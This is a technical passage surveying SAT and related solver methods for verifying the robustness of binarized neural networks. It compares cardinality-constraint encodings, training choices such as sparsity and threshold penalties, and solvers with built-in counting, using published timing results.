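The small network was trained without a penalty on high thresholds. About 94% of its weights are zero, but its first fully connected layer has 1,568 inputs, so a neuron in that layer has nonzero weights on roughly 90 of them. Some neurons' thresholds may therefore be high enough to make the cardinality network the smaller encoding.

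This is weak evidence, though. Both networks were easy, with typical queries taking less than a tenth of a second. Jia and Rinard also ran MiniSat with sequential counters on eight other convolutional networks, but didn't try cardinality networks on them. On four of those eight, the mean time was between 168 and 327 seconds. On another network, whose limits averaged 124, MiniSat ran out of memory. A more compact encoding could have helped most there. A reviewer of their paper had criticized the lack of a comparison with cardinality networks, which may be why the test covers so little.

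They also tried both encodings on a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. They plot the times on a logarithmic axis but don't rank the two encodings in the text. They do report that a modified MiniSat, which handles cardinality constraints directly instead of encoding them as clauses, was more than 100 times faster than the unmodified solver.

The same experiments indirectly compare counters with sorting. Z3, a general SMT solver, compiles counting constraints into sorting circuits when it needs them. It had a lower mean time than MiniSat with sequential counters on six of ten convolutional networks. On one MNIST network, Z3 took 2 seconds and MiniSat took 174, while on one CIFAR-10 network, MiniSat took 168 seconds and Z3 hit the one-hour limit on 92% of the images. The two solvers differ in much more than their encodings, so we can't tell from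 these results which encoding is better.

### Planning with learned networks

Solvers finished fastest with cardinality networks in every comparison in Say and Sanner's planning experiments. The 27 test problems came from four domains: navigating a maze, managing inventory, keeping a group of computers running, and escaping a dungeon with an enemy in it. For each domain, BNNs with two or three hidden layers of 36 to 128 neurons had learned how actions change the state. The plans covered 2 to 12 time steps.

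The MaxSAT solver MaxHS had one hour per problem on a laptop to find the best plan and prove that no better one existed. With cardinality networks, it found a plan for all 27 problems and proved 25 of the plans optimal. Average times ranged from 55 seconds for the stock-management problems to 1,627 seconds for the computer problems. Say and Sanner's scatter plot shows that cardinality networks were clearly faster than sequential counters on every problem.

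However, the older encoding used sequential counters and also treated the two directions of each neuron separately, which weakens unit propagation. Say and Sanner credit both the smaller formulas and the better propagation, but both changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The sequential counters that Narodytska and colleagues use for verification don't have this weakness, because a single grid of cells counts in both directions. The cardinality network's only remaining advantage over them would be its smaller size, with 8,826 clauses instead of 16,511 for a neuron with 128 inputs and a threshold of 64. A fair test would run both encodings in their two-way form on the same 27 problems.

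As mentioned earlier, Cheng and colleagues saw no benefit from sorting networks in their first tests.

There seem to be no published timings for totalizers on BNNs. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* lists several possible replacements for its cardinality networks, including encodings based on decision diagrams, but listing them doesn't show how fast solvers finish with them. Timings matter because, at a fan-in of 200, a totalizer uses far fewer variables than a sorting network but about a third more clauses, and the published results don't show which difference affects solving time more.

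### Conflicting results on other problems

Cardinality constraints also occur in scheduling, puzzles and many other problems, and researchers have compared encodings on those for two decades. Their conclusions disagree.

Donald Knuth, whose work Wynn summarizes, tested sequential counters and totalizers extensively and preferred totalizers. In the 2026 tests by Krapivin and colleagues, sequential counters beat the other established encodings on one kind of problem, and the number of clauses didn't reliably predict which encoding was fastest.

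Experiments have produced conflicting results even for the simplest constraint, "at most one". Wynn describes an experiment by Marques-Silva and Lynce on problems with many such constraints, where sequential counters were slower than the plain list of all pairs and their running times varied much more, unless the experimenters modified the solver. Krapivin and colleagues cite experiments in which linear-size encodings did much better than the list of pairs.

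Krapivin and colleagues point out that the fastest encoding depends on the solver and on how the rest of the problem is encoded, which is one likely reason for the disagreement.

### Very compact encodings

The 2026 encodings of "at most k of n" by Krapivin and colleagues are a useful test of whether unit propagation matters as much as most researchers assume, because they are very small but not propagation complete. One uses 4n + o(n) clauses when k grows more slowly than n, where o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with n. Another uses 2n + o(n) clauses when k grows more slowly than the cube root of n. The previous best encodings used about (k + 1)n clauses for k up to 5 and about 7n for larger k.

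Both use grid compression. To encode "at most 2 of 10,000", for example, they arrange the literals in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. If at most two literals are true, at most two columns contain a true literal. They copy those columns into a smaller grid of 100 rows and 15 columns, then use a sequential counter to allow at most two true cells there.

Two occupied columns of the large grid must not map to the same column of the small grid, because two true literals could then merge and be counted as one. Each column of the large grid therefore gets a pair of possible targets in the small grid, and no two columns get the same pair. The small grid's fifteen columns form 105 pairs, enough to give each large-grid column a different one. Any two different pairs leave each occupied column a target of its own. For example, if the occupied columns have the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the clauses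 block column 1 because both could use it, and the copies go to columns 2 and 3.

Each literal needs one clause to mark its column as occupied and another to copy it into the small grid, which makes 20,000 clauses. Blocking shared targets and counting in the small grid add about 10,000, for a total of about 30,000, compared with 49,993 for a sequential counter over all the literals.

For larger limits, the version with 4n clauses gives each column three possible targets and an auxiliary variable for each choice. Copying then takes three clauses per literal instead of one.

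Unit propagation misses inferences here. Suppose two literals are true, and their columns have the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. All the other literals must then be false. But the clauses only require the first literal to appear in column 1 or column 2 of the small grid, and unit propagation can't determine which. The counter therefore doesn't register either literal until the solver guesses.

Krapivin and colleagues tested these encodings with the solver CaDiCaL, mostly for a limit of 2. They compared them with the encodings in PySAT, a software library for SAT solving, and with the generalized product encoding, which is propagation complete. For a limit of 2, the generalized product encoding arranges the literals in a three-dimensional grid, projects the grid onto three faces, and allows at most two true positions on each face.

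The table shows the times for the largest unsatisfiable problem of each kind. The first kind has one constraint on how many of 3 million literals can be true, and three clauses that each require a true literal in a different set of ten. In the second, a few machines with limited capacity must run slightly too many jobs. The third requires a path through a layered graph that visits fewer vertices than any path can.

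| Encoding | Single limit | Machines and jobs | Layered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter | 0.85 s | 1.07 s | 3.99 s |
| Cardinality network | not listed | 1.10 s | 7.95 s |
| Modulo totalizer | not listed | 0.94 s | not listed |
| Generalized product | 10.01 s | 1.20 s | 7.10 s |
| Grid compression, 2n version | 0.43 s | 10.47 s | 5.09 s |

On the single limit, grid compression was twice as fast as the sequential counter, which was the fastest PySAT encoding on that test. The generalized product encoding was more than ten times slower than the counter, even though it is propagation complete and has fewer clauses.

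The result reversed for machines and jobs. This problem resembles the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes. Proving the principle seems to require the solver to go through all the possibilities. Krapivin and colleagues suggest that propagation completeness may be necessary in such cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because the modulo totalizer isn't propagation complete in general either, and it was the fastest encoding in that column.

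Grid compression does not suit dense neurons, because they would occupy nearly every column. It may suit neurons with low thresholds, since the average limit of 2.7 in Jia and Rinard's larger network is small enough.

Their fan-in may still be too low for the method to help. For "at most 2 of 100", the construction above and a sequential counter each take about 500 clauses. The method starts to save clauses at thousands of literals, and the timings for a single limit start at 100,000 literals.

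An encoding must also cover both directions of a neuron's constraint. If a neuron with threshold 3 is off, at most two literals are true, which suits grid compression. If it is on, at least three are true, so at most n − 3 are false. That limit is close to n, so an encoder would have to use a counter or another encoding for this direction.

### The order of the literals

The order of the literals in a cardinality constraint doesn't affect the constraint's meaning, but it determines what the auxiliary variables in the encoding mean. *The Impact of Literal Sorting on Cardinality Constraint Encodings* (Reeves, Filipe et al., 2025) found that literal order can affect solving time more than the type of encoding. Placing related literals next to each other improved the solver's performance with several encodings on benchmarks from the MaxSAT competition.

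Suppose a neuron reads 100 pixels, 50 from the left half of an image and 50 from the right. If the literals are in that order, a balanced totalizer has a variable for "at least 20 of the left-half literals are true". If the solver derives that fewer than 20 of these literals can be true, it can record this as a clause with a single literal. If the order is random, every large group mixes the two halves, so no variable has this meaning. Expressing the same fact using only the original literals would take about 4.7 × 10¹³ clauses, one for every set of 20 out of 50.

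The order of the literals affects totalizers and sequential counters differently. A totalizer counts separate groups, so related literals need to be in the same branch of its tree. A sequential counter only counts from the beginning of the list. It has a variable for "at least 20 of the first 50" but none for "at least 20 of the last 50", because the count for the last 50 is the difference between two running totals. With a sequential counter, it therefore also matters which group comes first.

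Reordering the literals changes neither the formula size nor the strength of unit propagation, so these can't explain the effect. Reeves and colleagues attribute it to learning, since well-chosen groups let the solver reason about many literals at once.

*Reencoding Unique Literal Clauses* (Sheng, Reeves and Heule, 2025), a related study, supports this. It modifies CaDiCaL to replace certain clauses with new ones that contain counter-like variables. Such a variable might mean that the chosen object is in the first half of a list, so setting it to false immediately restricts the object to the second half. The change let CaDiCaL solve dozens of additional competition formulas, but shuffling a formula beforehand made the results worse. Sheng and colleagues now sort the literals by the formula's structure first.

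Literal order seems to be untested on BNNs, although encoding each neuron requires choosing an order. In the first layer, an obvious choice is to group neighbouring pixels. Neurons in a fully connected hidden layer have no natural neighbours, but an encoder could group those with similar outgoing weights.

Using the same input order for every neuron in a layer can also allow shorter proofs. In the earlier example of two neurons with opposite weights, a short proof existed because both counters read the inputs in the same order, so their partial counts matched. A separate order for each neuron might suit that neuron better but would destroy such matches. Determining which effect is stronger requires an experiment.

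### How far the rankings carry over to neurons

Most of the evidence from other problems concerns limits that must hold and are often small. A neuron's constraint can be true or false, and in a dense network its threshold is near half the fan-in. A sequential counter for "at most 2" has two or three rows, while one for a threshold of 392 has 392. Good results for counters with small limits are therefore weak evidence about dense neurons, but they are more relevant to sparse networks with low thresholds and to limits on the number of changed pixels.

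The choice of solver is another problem. MiniSat was originally designed in 2003, and solvers have changed a good deal since then. CaDiCaL can now re-encode parts of a formula, as in the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, which may reduce the penalty for a poor initial encoding. Krapivin and colleagues repeated their tests with Kissat, another recent solver, and saw similar trends, so their rankings don't depend on a single solver. There is no similar check with a second solver for the BNN comparisons.

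Running times also fluctuate. In the layered-graph test, the cardinality network was the fastest encoding with 2,000 vertices per layer, at 0.85 seconds, and the slowest with 2,500, at 6.50 seconds. On satisfiable versions of the machine problem, the modulo totalizer took 8 milliseconds at one size and 624 milliseconds at the next. Jia and Rinard's comparison reduces this fluctuation by averaging over 40 images, but it covers only one trained network of each kind, so a difference of less than a factor of two could easily disappear or reverse with another network.

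For BNNs, cardinality networks seem to be faster when thresholds are near the middle of their range, and sequential counters when thresholds are low. Formula sizes and both sets of timings support this, but one set covers only two easy networks, and the other compares cardinality networks with a weakened form of the sequential counter.

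## How do width, depth and sparsity change the solving time?

Changing the network has altered BNN solving times by factors of thousands, whereas switching between encodings altered them by a factor of two or three. The network matters this much because some trained networks are far easier to analyse than others that classify images almost as well.

Most of the measurements come from Jia and Rinard, who mainly used MiniSatCS, their solver that handles cardinality constraints directly. We can't use its times to judge how long a solver would take on a CNF encoding. For some networks, though, they also ran MiniSat on clauses from sequential counters, so we can check whether an effect also appears there.

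### Fewer weights

In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues changed how they trained a network to make it easier for SAT solvers. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, and 623,000 weights. They made the weights sparse by setting those below a cutoff of 0.03 or 0.04 to 0. In some versions they added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the real-valued weights and so pushes more of them below the cutoff.

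They also trained neurons to be stable, meaning no allowed change to the image can flip their output. During training, they passed the lowest and highest possible inputs through the network to bound each neuron's normalized value, and rewarded neurons whose two bounds had the same sign. About 40% of the neurons became stable, and the encoder can replace each with a constant, which also helps unit propagation.

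The table shows the results for MNIST, with formula sizes for changes of up to 5 grey levels per pixel:

| Training | Accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | 96.5% | 623,000 | mostly ran out of memory | mostly ran out of memory |
| Sparse | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Sparse, stabilized | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| Sparse, L1 penalty | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
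| Sparse, L1 penalty, stabilized | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy very little here, and raised it on pictures of clothing (from 82.1% to 84.1%) and on digits with photographs behind them (from 74.3% to 78.2%).

As a network becomes sparser, its formula shrinks faster than its number of weights because a sequential counter grows with the square of the fan-in. With a threshold of half the fan-in, a first-layer neuron that keeps 39 of its 784 inputs needs 400 counter cells instead of 154,056.

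The solver, Glucose, had 100 seconds for each query. It solved none of the queries about the dense networks. For the sparse networks, it solved at least 95% of the queries in every setting except one. The L1 penalty helped a lot on MNIST and slightly on the other two datasets. Stabilization made solving three to six times faster.

Sparsity also helped with counting misclassified inputs. Among MNIST images known to have a counterexample, an approximate counter finished within ten minutes on 71% for the sparse network and 100% for the network with the L1 penalty.

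### Where the zeros are

The share of zeros in the whole network can be a misleading guide to solving time. Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, one with 81% zeros and the other with 84%. MiniSatCS averaged 756 seconds per image on the first and 0.002 seconds on the second.

The 81% network used the same kind of cutoff as Narodytska and colleagues. For the other, Jia and Rinard gave every weight a second trainable number, called a mask, and set the weight to 0 when its mask was negative. Training can then decide separately whether to keep a weight and which sign it should have. The two methods put the zeros in very different places:

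| Layer | Weights | Neurons | Zeros with cutoff | Zeros with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 256 | 3,136 | 16% | 91% |
| Second convolutional | 8,192 | 1,568 | 40% | 90% |
| Fully connected | 156,800 | 100 | 84% | 83% |
| Output | 1,000 | 10 | 36% | 92% |

The fully connected layer has 94% of the weights, so it almost entirely determines the overall percentage. But a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so the second convolutional layer has 1,568 neurons with only 5% of the weights. These neurons have an average of 154 inputs each with the cutoff and 26 with the mask. If all thresholds were half the fan-in, sequential counters for this layer would require about 37 million clauses with the cutoff and 1.1 million with the mask.

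That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. By the same estimate, the whole formula would be only about five times as large with the cutoff, but solving took almost 400,000 times as long.

Part of the reason may be that a change in the image can spread further with the cutoff than with the mask. A first-layer neuron has 13 input pixels on average with the cutoff, but only 1.4 with the mask. If one pixel in ten can flip, and these pixels are scattered at random, about 75% of first-layer neurons have at least one such input with the cutoff, compared with 14% with the mask. A second-layer neuron would then have up to 115 uncertain inputs with the cutoff and about four with the mask. These numbers are rough, because the pixels that can flip in a real image aren't scattered at random.

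The same effect appears when the constraints are encoded as clauses. On CIFAR-10, MiniSat took a mean of 327 seconds per image on a cutoff network with 82% zero weights, and 7% of the queries hit the one-hour limit. It took 4 seconds on a mask network with 79% zero weights, although that network has more non-zero weights.

But the networks differ in more than where their zeros are. On MNIST, the solver proved about half of the test images robust for the mask network and none for the cutoff network. Each result also comes from a single training run.

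Balance alone did not make Jia and Rinard's larger convolutional network quick to solve. After ordinary training on MNIST, the cutoff version took a mean of 2,522 seconds and the mask version 2,595, and about 70% of the queries reached the time limit with either version. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the neurons' high thresholds.

### Lower thresholds

Jia and Rinard write each neuron's constraint as "at most b of n literals are true". To keep the limit b low, they add a penalty to the training objective for each neuron:

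η · max(b − 5, 0)

η sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero for limits up to 5. Limits close to n would be as easy as low ones, but training needs only one of these options, so penalizing only high values of b is enough.

The next table shows the effect on the larger network, which they trained to resist changes to the pixels. The times are means for MiniSatCS over 40 images, and the accuracy is for unchanged images:

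| η | MNIST: mean b | Time | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: mean b | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.9% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.9% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.4% | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.8% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 97.0% | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.8% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.3% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.2% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty made solving almost 500,000 times faster and reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The loss was much larger on CIFAR-10, where even the weakest penalty reduced accuracy by 13 points. But that penalty also raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack from 15.3% to 27.1%.

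Jia and Rinard give three reasons why low limits should help. One is that a lower limit makes the sequential counters smaller, and so the formula too. That reason can't explain the times in the table, since MiniSatCS doesn't use sequential counters.

A low limit also lets the solver detect earlier that a constraint is false. With 100 literals, the solver can infer that "at most b" is false after four true literals if b is 3, but only after 51 if b is 50. However, inferring that the constraint holds takes 97 false literals if b is 3, compared with 50 if b is 50. A low limit therefore helps most when the number of true literals often exceeds it.

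The remaining reason is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an output is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a constant. If every literal is an independent fair coin, the output is least predictable when b is n/2 and more predictable the further b is from n/2. With 100 literals, the entropy is 0.995 bits for b = 50 but only 0.19 bits for b = 40. A solver that guesses the likelier value of a low-entropy output will usually be right.

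Trained networks can't match the coin model closely. With 60 fair coins and b = 3, the constraint would hold for only about one input in 30 trillion, so the neuron would be useless. In a working network with such low limits, most of the literals must usually be false. The output may still be fairly predictable, but we can't use the coin model to estimate how predictable.

Low cardinality limits also help when the constraints are encoded as clauses. MiniSat ran out of memory on the larger CIFAR-10 network without the penalty, but took a mean of 0.22 seconds with it.

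A low average isn't enough if a few neurons keep high limits. The evidence comes from versions of the larger MNIST network with ordinary training:

| Training method | Mean b | Largest b | Mean time, MiniSatCS | Hit the one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, penalty | 4.3 | 146 | 886 s | 20% |
| Cutoff, tenfold penalty | 3.2 | 158 | 342 s | 5% |
| Mask, penalty | 3.8 | 22 | 0.66 s | 0% |

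The network with the tenfold penalty has the lowest mean limit of the three, but it took about 500 times as long to solve as the mask network. It was also less accurate, with 92.9% compared with 96.9%. A few neurons with high limits seem to be enough to make a network hard to solve, although the cutoff networks probably also have less balanced layers.

### How much the input may change

Allowing larger changes makes the search larger, and how much slower it gets depends on the network. Jia and Rinard checked the same four MNIST networks against three limits on the change to each pixel. The mean solving times, again for MiniSatCS, are in milliseconds:

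| Network | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained to resist 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 71.3 |
| Larger, trained to resist 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 126.9 |
| Small, trained to resist 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Larger, trained to resist 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Tripling the allowed change made the solver almost 180 times slower on the first network and only 1.5 times slower on the third.

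The search grows with the limit because more pixels can cross a rounding boundary. At a limit of 0.1, only pixels close to a boundary can cross it, while at 0.3, nearly every pixel that isn't black can.

Jia and Rinard suggest that robust networks react less to changes in the input, so the solver can learn simpler clauses about them. They also note that stronger training against attacks usually produces sparser weights. Sparsity can't explain the larger network's speedup, though, because the version trained to resist changes of 0.3 has fewer zero weights (87% instead of 91%) and was still over 30 times faster at the largest limit.

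*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* counted the misclassified images up to five pixel flips away from each of 30 test images, with a 24-hour limit on each count. For its largest network, every count within two flips finished, but one timed out at three flips, four at four flips and 17 at five. There are 5,051 images within two flips of a 10 × 10 image and about 75 million at exactly five, so the search space grew much faster than the number of timeouts.

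Allowing larger changes to the input can also make a query easier, because counterexamples become common. On two of three datasets, Narodytska and colleagues found that CPLEX, an integer programming solver, was slowest for medium-sized changes and faster for both small and large ones. They didn't see this pattern with the SAT solver.

### Depth and width

No published experiment seems to vary only the depth of a BNN and measure the effect on a SAT solver. The usual benchmark comes from *Quantitative Verification*, which used four architectures on images of 100 binary pixels. The table shows how many of its 30 counts at five flips timed out for each:

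| Hidden layers | Timeouts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 17 |

The largest network is both the widest and the deepest, so we can't tell from its timeouts whether width or depth matters more. Comparing the network that has one layer of 100 with the one that has layers of 100 and 50 comes closest to isolating depth, since their architectures differ only by the extra layer. The deeper network had four more timeouts, which suggests that depth makes counting harder. But the network with layers of 50 and 20 is also deeper than the one with a single layer of 100, and it had no timeouts. These times are for counting solutions, which takes many solver calls, not for finding one counterexample.

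In 2025, Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark's 960 robustness formulas with newer solvers, but they report results only for the whole set, not for each architecture.

Kim and Luedtke provide better evidence on depth, but for integer programming. They trained nine dense MNIST networks, and some differ only by additional layers of 100 neurons. For ten images per network, they searched for the largest total change to the pixels against which they could prove the answer safe within an hour. A change of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white. These are the results for their basic single-program formulation, with geometric means for the times:

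| Hidden layers | Largest change proved safe, mean | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 29 s |
| 100, 100, 100 | 6.28 | 58 s |
| 200, 100 | 6.48 | 120 s |
| 200, 100, 100 | 6.35 | 296 s |
| 200, 100, 100, 100 | 5.06 | 268 s |
| 300, 200 | 5.45 | 780 s |
| 300, 200, 100 | 4.30 | 612 s |
| 300, 200, 100, 100 | 3.89 | 583 s |

Doubling the first hidden layer from 100 to 200 neurons made the queries four to five times slower. Adding a third layer to the two narrower networks made their queries two to two and a half times slower.

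Solving times for the widest networks fall with depth, probably because the search gave deeper networks easier queries. When a query fails or times out, the search tries a smaller change next. The largest change proved safe is a better guide to how depth affects difficulty, and it fell with every added layer. It also depends on how robust each network is, so part of that fall may not be due to the solver.

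Depth may also hurt integer programming more than SAT, because integer programming solvers rely on fractional solutions, which CDCL solvers don't use. The gap between the best fractional solution and the best integer solution widened with each added layer, for example from 121% to 137% and then 144% in the networks that start with 200 neurons.

### Formula size and solving time

Formula size matters most when the formula is too large to fit into memory, and so can't be solved, or when the network is so easy that building the formula takes longer than solving it. For the larger MNIST network trained to resist perturbations of 0.3, Jia and Rinard took an average of 0.114 seconds to build each formula and 0.004 seconds to solve it.

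Between these extremes, formula size is a poor predictor of solving time. When Narodytska and colleagues stabilized their MNIST network with the L1 penalty, its formulas grew from 20,000 to 33,000 clauses, but the solver finished faster. The stabilized network was also easier to fool, with counterexamples for 43 of 100 images instead of 13, which may have shortened many searches.

Training against attacks can also matter more than size. Jia and Rinard trained their larger MNIST network twice with the mask and the threshold penalty, once normally and once to resist changes of 0.3. The two versions have similar shares of zeros (89% and 87%) and similar mean limits (3.8 and 2.7), so their clause encodings should be similar in size. MiniSat averaged 226 seconds on the normal version and 0.24 seconds on the robust one. However, the normal version's highest limit is 22, compared with 7 for the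 robust one, so robustness may not account for the whole difference.

A shallow, sparse network with extreme thresholds can still be hard to solve in the worst case. Goyal and Dutta prove NP-completeness using networks with only two layers of neurons. Each neuron is an OR or an AND, which is easy to encode, but together the neurons can represent any SAT problem.

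## Is it better to let the solver count without clauses?

A solver can also store a neuron as a list of literals with a threshold and an output variable, and count the true literals in its own code. Jia and Rinard built such a solver for BNNs, MiniSatCS, in 2020, and Yang and colleagues built another, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, in 2025. In both teams' tests, built-in counting outperformed clause encodings by average factors between about 25 and 5,000.

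Letting the solver count without clauses also makes the formula much smaller. The 2018 architecture of Narodytska and colleagues has about 197,000 weights in its hidden layers, so the solver stores about 197,000 literals. Sequential counters need about 129 million clauses for the same network when all pixels are free.

### Two counters per neuron

A CDCL solver can use any constraint, not just clauses, as long as it can infer values from the constraint and explain each inference with a clause when it analyses a conflict.

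For each neuron, CryptoMiniSat-BNN keeps two numbers: T, how many of the literals are true, and U, how many are still unassigned. When a variable gets a value, the solver looks up the neurons that contain it. A literal that becomes true raises T by one and lowers U by one, and a literal that becomes false only lowers U. The sum T + U is therefore the highest count the neuron can still reach. After each update, the solver compares these numbers with the threshold k:

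| Output v | Condition | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| true | T + U < k | reports a conflict |
| true | T + U = k | makes all unassigned literals true |
| false | T ≥ k | reports a conflict |
| false | T = k − 1 | makes all unassigned literals false |
| unassigned | T ≥ k | makes v true |
| unassigned | T + U < k | makes v false |

Take the neuron with five inputs again:

v ↔ (x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ + x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 3)

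Suppose v is true and the solver then sets x₁ and x₂ to false:

| Event | T | U | T + U | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v becomes true | 0 | 5 | 5 | none |
| x₁ becomes false | 0 | 4 | 4 | none |
| x₂ becomes false | 0 | 3 | 3 | x₃ false, x₄ true, x₅ false |

If x₄ later plays a part in a conflict, the solver needs to know why x₄ is true. Only then does it write the reason down as a clause:

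¬v ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄

This is one of the twenty clauses that encode the neuron without auxiliary variables. Every reason that CryptoMiniSat-BNN generates for a neuron's inference comes from that direct encoding, so the solver works as if it had the complete list of clauses but writes out only those that a conflict requires.

Counting without clauses finds the same four inferences as a sequential counter, so it doesn't let the solver deduce more from a single neuron, but it makes those inferences with less computation. In a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, making the first literal true changes two numbers, while in a sequential counter it sets a row of 393 cells.

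MiniSatCS works on the same principle but writes its constraints as "at most" instead of "at least". Yang and colleagues also point out a difference in the clauses. Suppose v is false and l₁ to l₄ are all true, although only two may be. MiniSatCS puts all four into the conflict clause:

v ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₂ ∨ ¬l₃ ∨ ¬l₄

Three true literals are enough for a conflict, so CryptoMiniSat-BNN leaves one out. The shorter clause rules out twice as many assignments.

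MiniSatCS extends MiniSat 2.2, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN extends CryptoMiniSat, a more modern solver that also handles XOR constraints (which require an odd number of literals to be true). In *Adding Cardinality Constraint Support to CryptoMiniSat for Analysing Neural Networks*, Palanek and Kovásznai had already given CryptoMiniSat built-in support for plain cardinality constraints, modelled on MiniCARD. They hoped this would make it possible to count a BNN's solutions, which Yang and colleagues later did with reified constraints.

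Both solvers answered all 960 robustness queries from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast on average, and its slowest query took 75 seconds, compared with 309 for MiniSatCS. Since the underlying solvers differ, we can't tell how much of the speedup comes from the shorter clauses.

Comparing MiniSatCS with MiniSat better isolates the effect of counting without clauses, because MiniSatCS is a modified version of MiniSat, but Jia and Rinard changed more than the counting. They also made MiniSatCS guess variables' values at random and switched off phase saving, which reuses a variable's last value, because both changes made BNN verification faster. If MiniSat ran with its usual settings, part of the speedup comes from these changes.

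### Two inequalities per neuron

A pseudo-Boolean solver accepts linear inequalities over Boolean variables, so it needs neither clauses nor special code for neurons. Two inequalities describe the neuron with five inputs:

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅ + 3¬v ≥ 3

¬l₁ + ¬l₂ + ¬l₃ + ¬l₄ + ¬l₅ + 3v ≥ 3

If v is true, the first inequality requires at least three true literals. If v is false, the term 3¬v alone satisfies the first inequality, and the second requires a minimum number of false literals. In general, the coefficient of ¬v in the first inequality is k, and the coefficient of v in the second is n − k + 1.

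The solver can make all four inferences from these inequalities. For example, if l₁, l₂ and l₃ are false, the other two literals can add at most 2 to the first inequality, so ¬v must be true.

When such a solver reaches a conflict, it can learn a new inequality instead of a clause. It does this by cutting-planes reasoning, which has two main rules. The solver may add inequalities together, multiplying them first if necessary, and replace x + ¬x by 1. It may also divide an inequality by a positive integer and round up. From

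x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1

addition gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and since the left-hand side is an integer, it must be at least 2.

These rules can combine whole neurons at once. For the two neurons with opposite weights and 101 inputs, adding their first inequalities gives 51¬v₁ + 51¬v₂ ≥ 1, and dividing by 51 gives ¬v₁ + ¬v₂ ≥ 1, so the neurons can't both be on.

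One reviewer objected that Jia and Rinard hadn't compared their solver, MiniSatCS, with pseudo-Boolean solvers. Those solvers already handled cardinality constraints without auxiliary variables, and a reified constraint needs only two inequalities. The reviewer expected a much smaller speedup over such a solver. Jia and Rinard replied that existing solvers with built-in cardinality constraints didn't support reified ones, and that they had already compared MiniSatCS with Z3, which does. The other reviewers considered earlier BNN methods a fair baseline, but the final decision included a request for more comparisons.

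The published paper includes RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver, with two inequalities per neuron. These are mean times in seconds over 40 images, with a one-hour limit per image. "Mask" and "cutoff" are the two ways of making weights sparse, and "penalty" is the training penalty on high thresholds:

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | MiniSat on clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, mask | 0.002 | 0.048 | 2.2 |
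| MNIST, larger, mask, penalty | 0.66 | 34 | 226 |
| MNIST, larger, cutoff, penalty, trained against attacks | 0.034 | 2.9 | 174 |
| CIFAR-10, small, cutoff | 0.27 | 0.36 | 327 |
| CIFAR-10, larger, mask, penalty | 1.4 | 19 | 168 |
| CIFAR-10, larger, mask, trained against attacks | 206 | 301 | out of memory |

The reviewer was largely right. RoundingSat had a lower mean time than MiniSat on all ten networks for which Jia and Rinard report times for both solvers. On the small CIFAR-10 network, MiniSatCS was over 1,200 times faster than MiniSat but only 1.35 times faster than RoundingSat. Still, MiniSatCS was faster than RoundingSat on every network, and on one it was 86 times faster.

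The two solvers may differ more than the last row suggests. About two of the 40 queries hit the time limit with MiniSatCS and three with RoundingSat. Two queries at the 3,600-second limit account for 180 seconds of the 206-second average, and it is unknown how long either solver would have needed to complete its unfinished queries.

### Integer programming

Integer programming solvers also work with linear inequalities. If the best fractional solution doesn't settle the question, they branch, splitting the problem into smaller ones, for example by setting a variable to 0 in one and 1 in another.

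In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues compared this approach with clauses. They gave the integer programming solver SCIP one set of inequalities and the SAT solver Glucose the sequential-counter clauses, with 300 seconds per query. For each of three datasets, they used 200 images and three limits on the change to each pixel, which makes 600 queries per dataset:

| Dataset | SCIP | Glucose | Glucose, network in two parts |
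|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 443 | 558 | 540 |
| Rotated digits | 450 | 568 | 593 |
| Digits on photographs | 280 | 402 | 426 |
| All 1,800 queries | 1,173 | 1,528 | 1,559 |

The last column is for a two-stage search. The solver first looks for an allowed image and the first-layer outputs that image produces. It then checks whether those outputs can lead to a wrong answer in the rest of the network. If they can't, the solver works out which of the outputs are responsible, forbids that combination, and tries again. The first layer has few outputs compared with the number of variables in the whole formula, so one failure can rule out many images.

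Encoding the constraints as clauses clearly worked better. On MNIST, the integer programming solver SCIP averaged about 30 seconds on the queries it solved, against nearly 80 for the SAT solver Glucose, but SCIP probably solved the easier ones. The result is mainly of historical interest now, because it comes from one integer programming solver with a basic set of inequalities.

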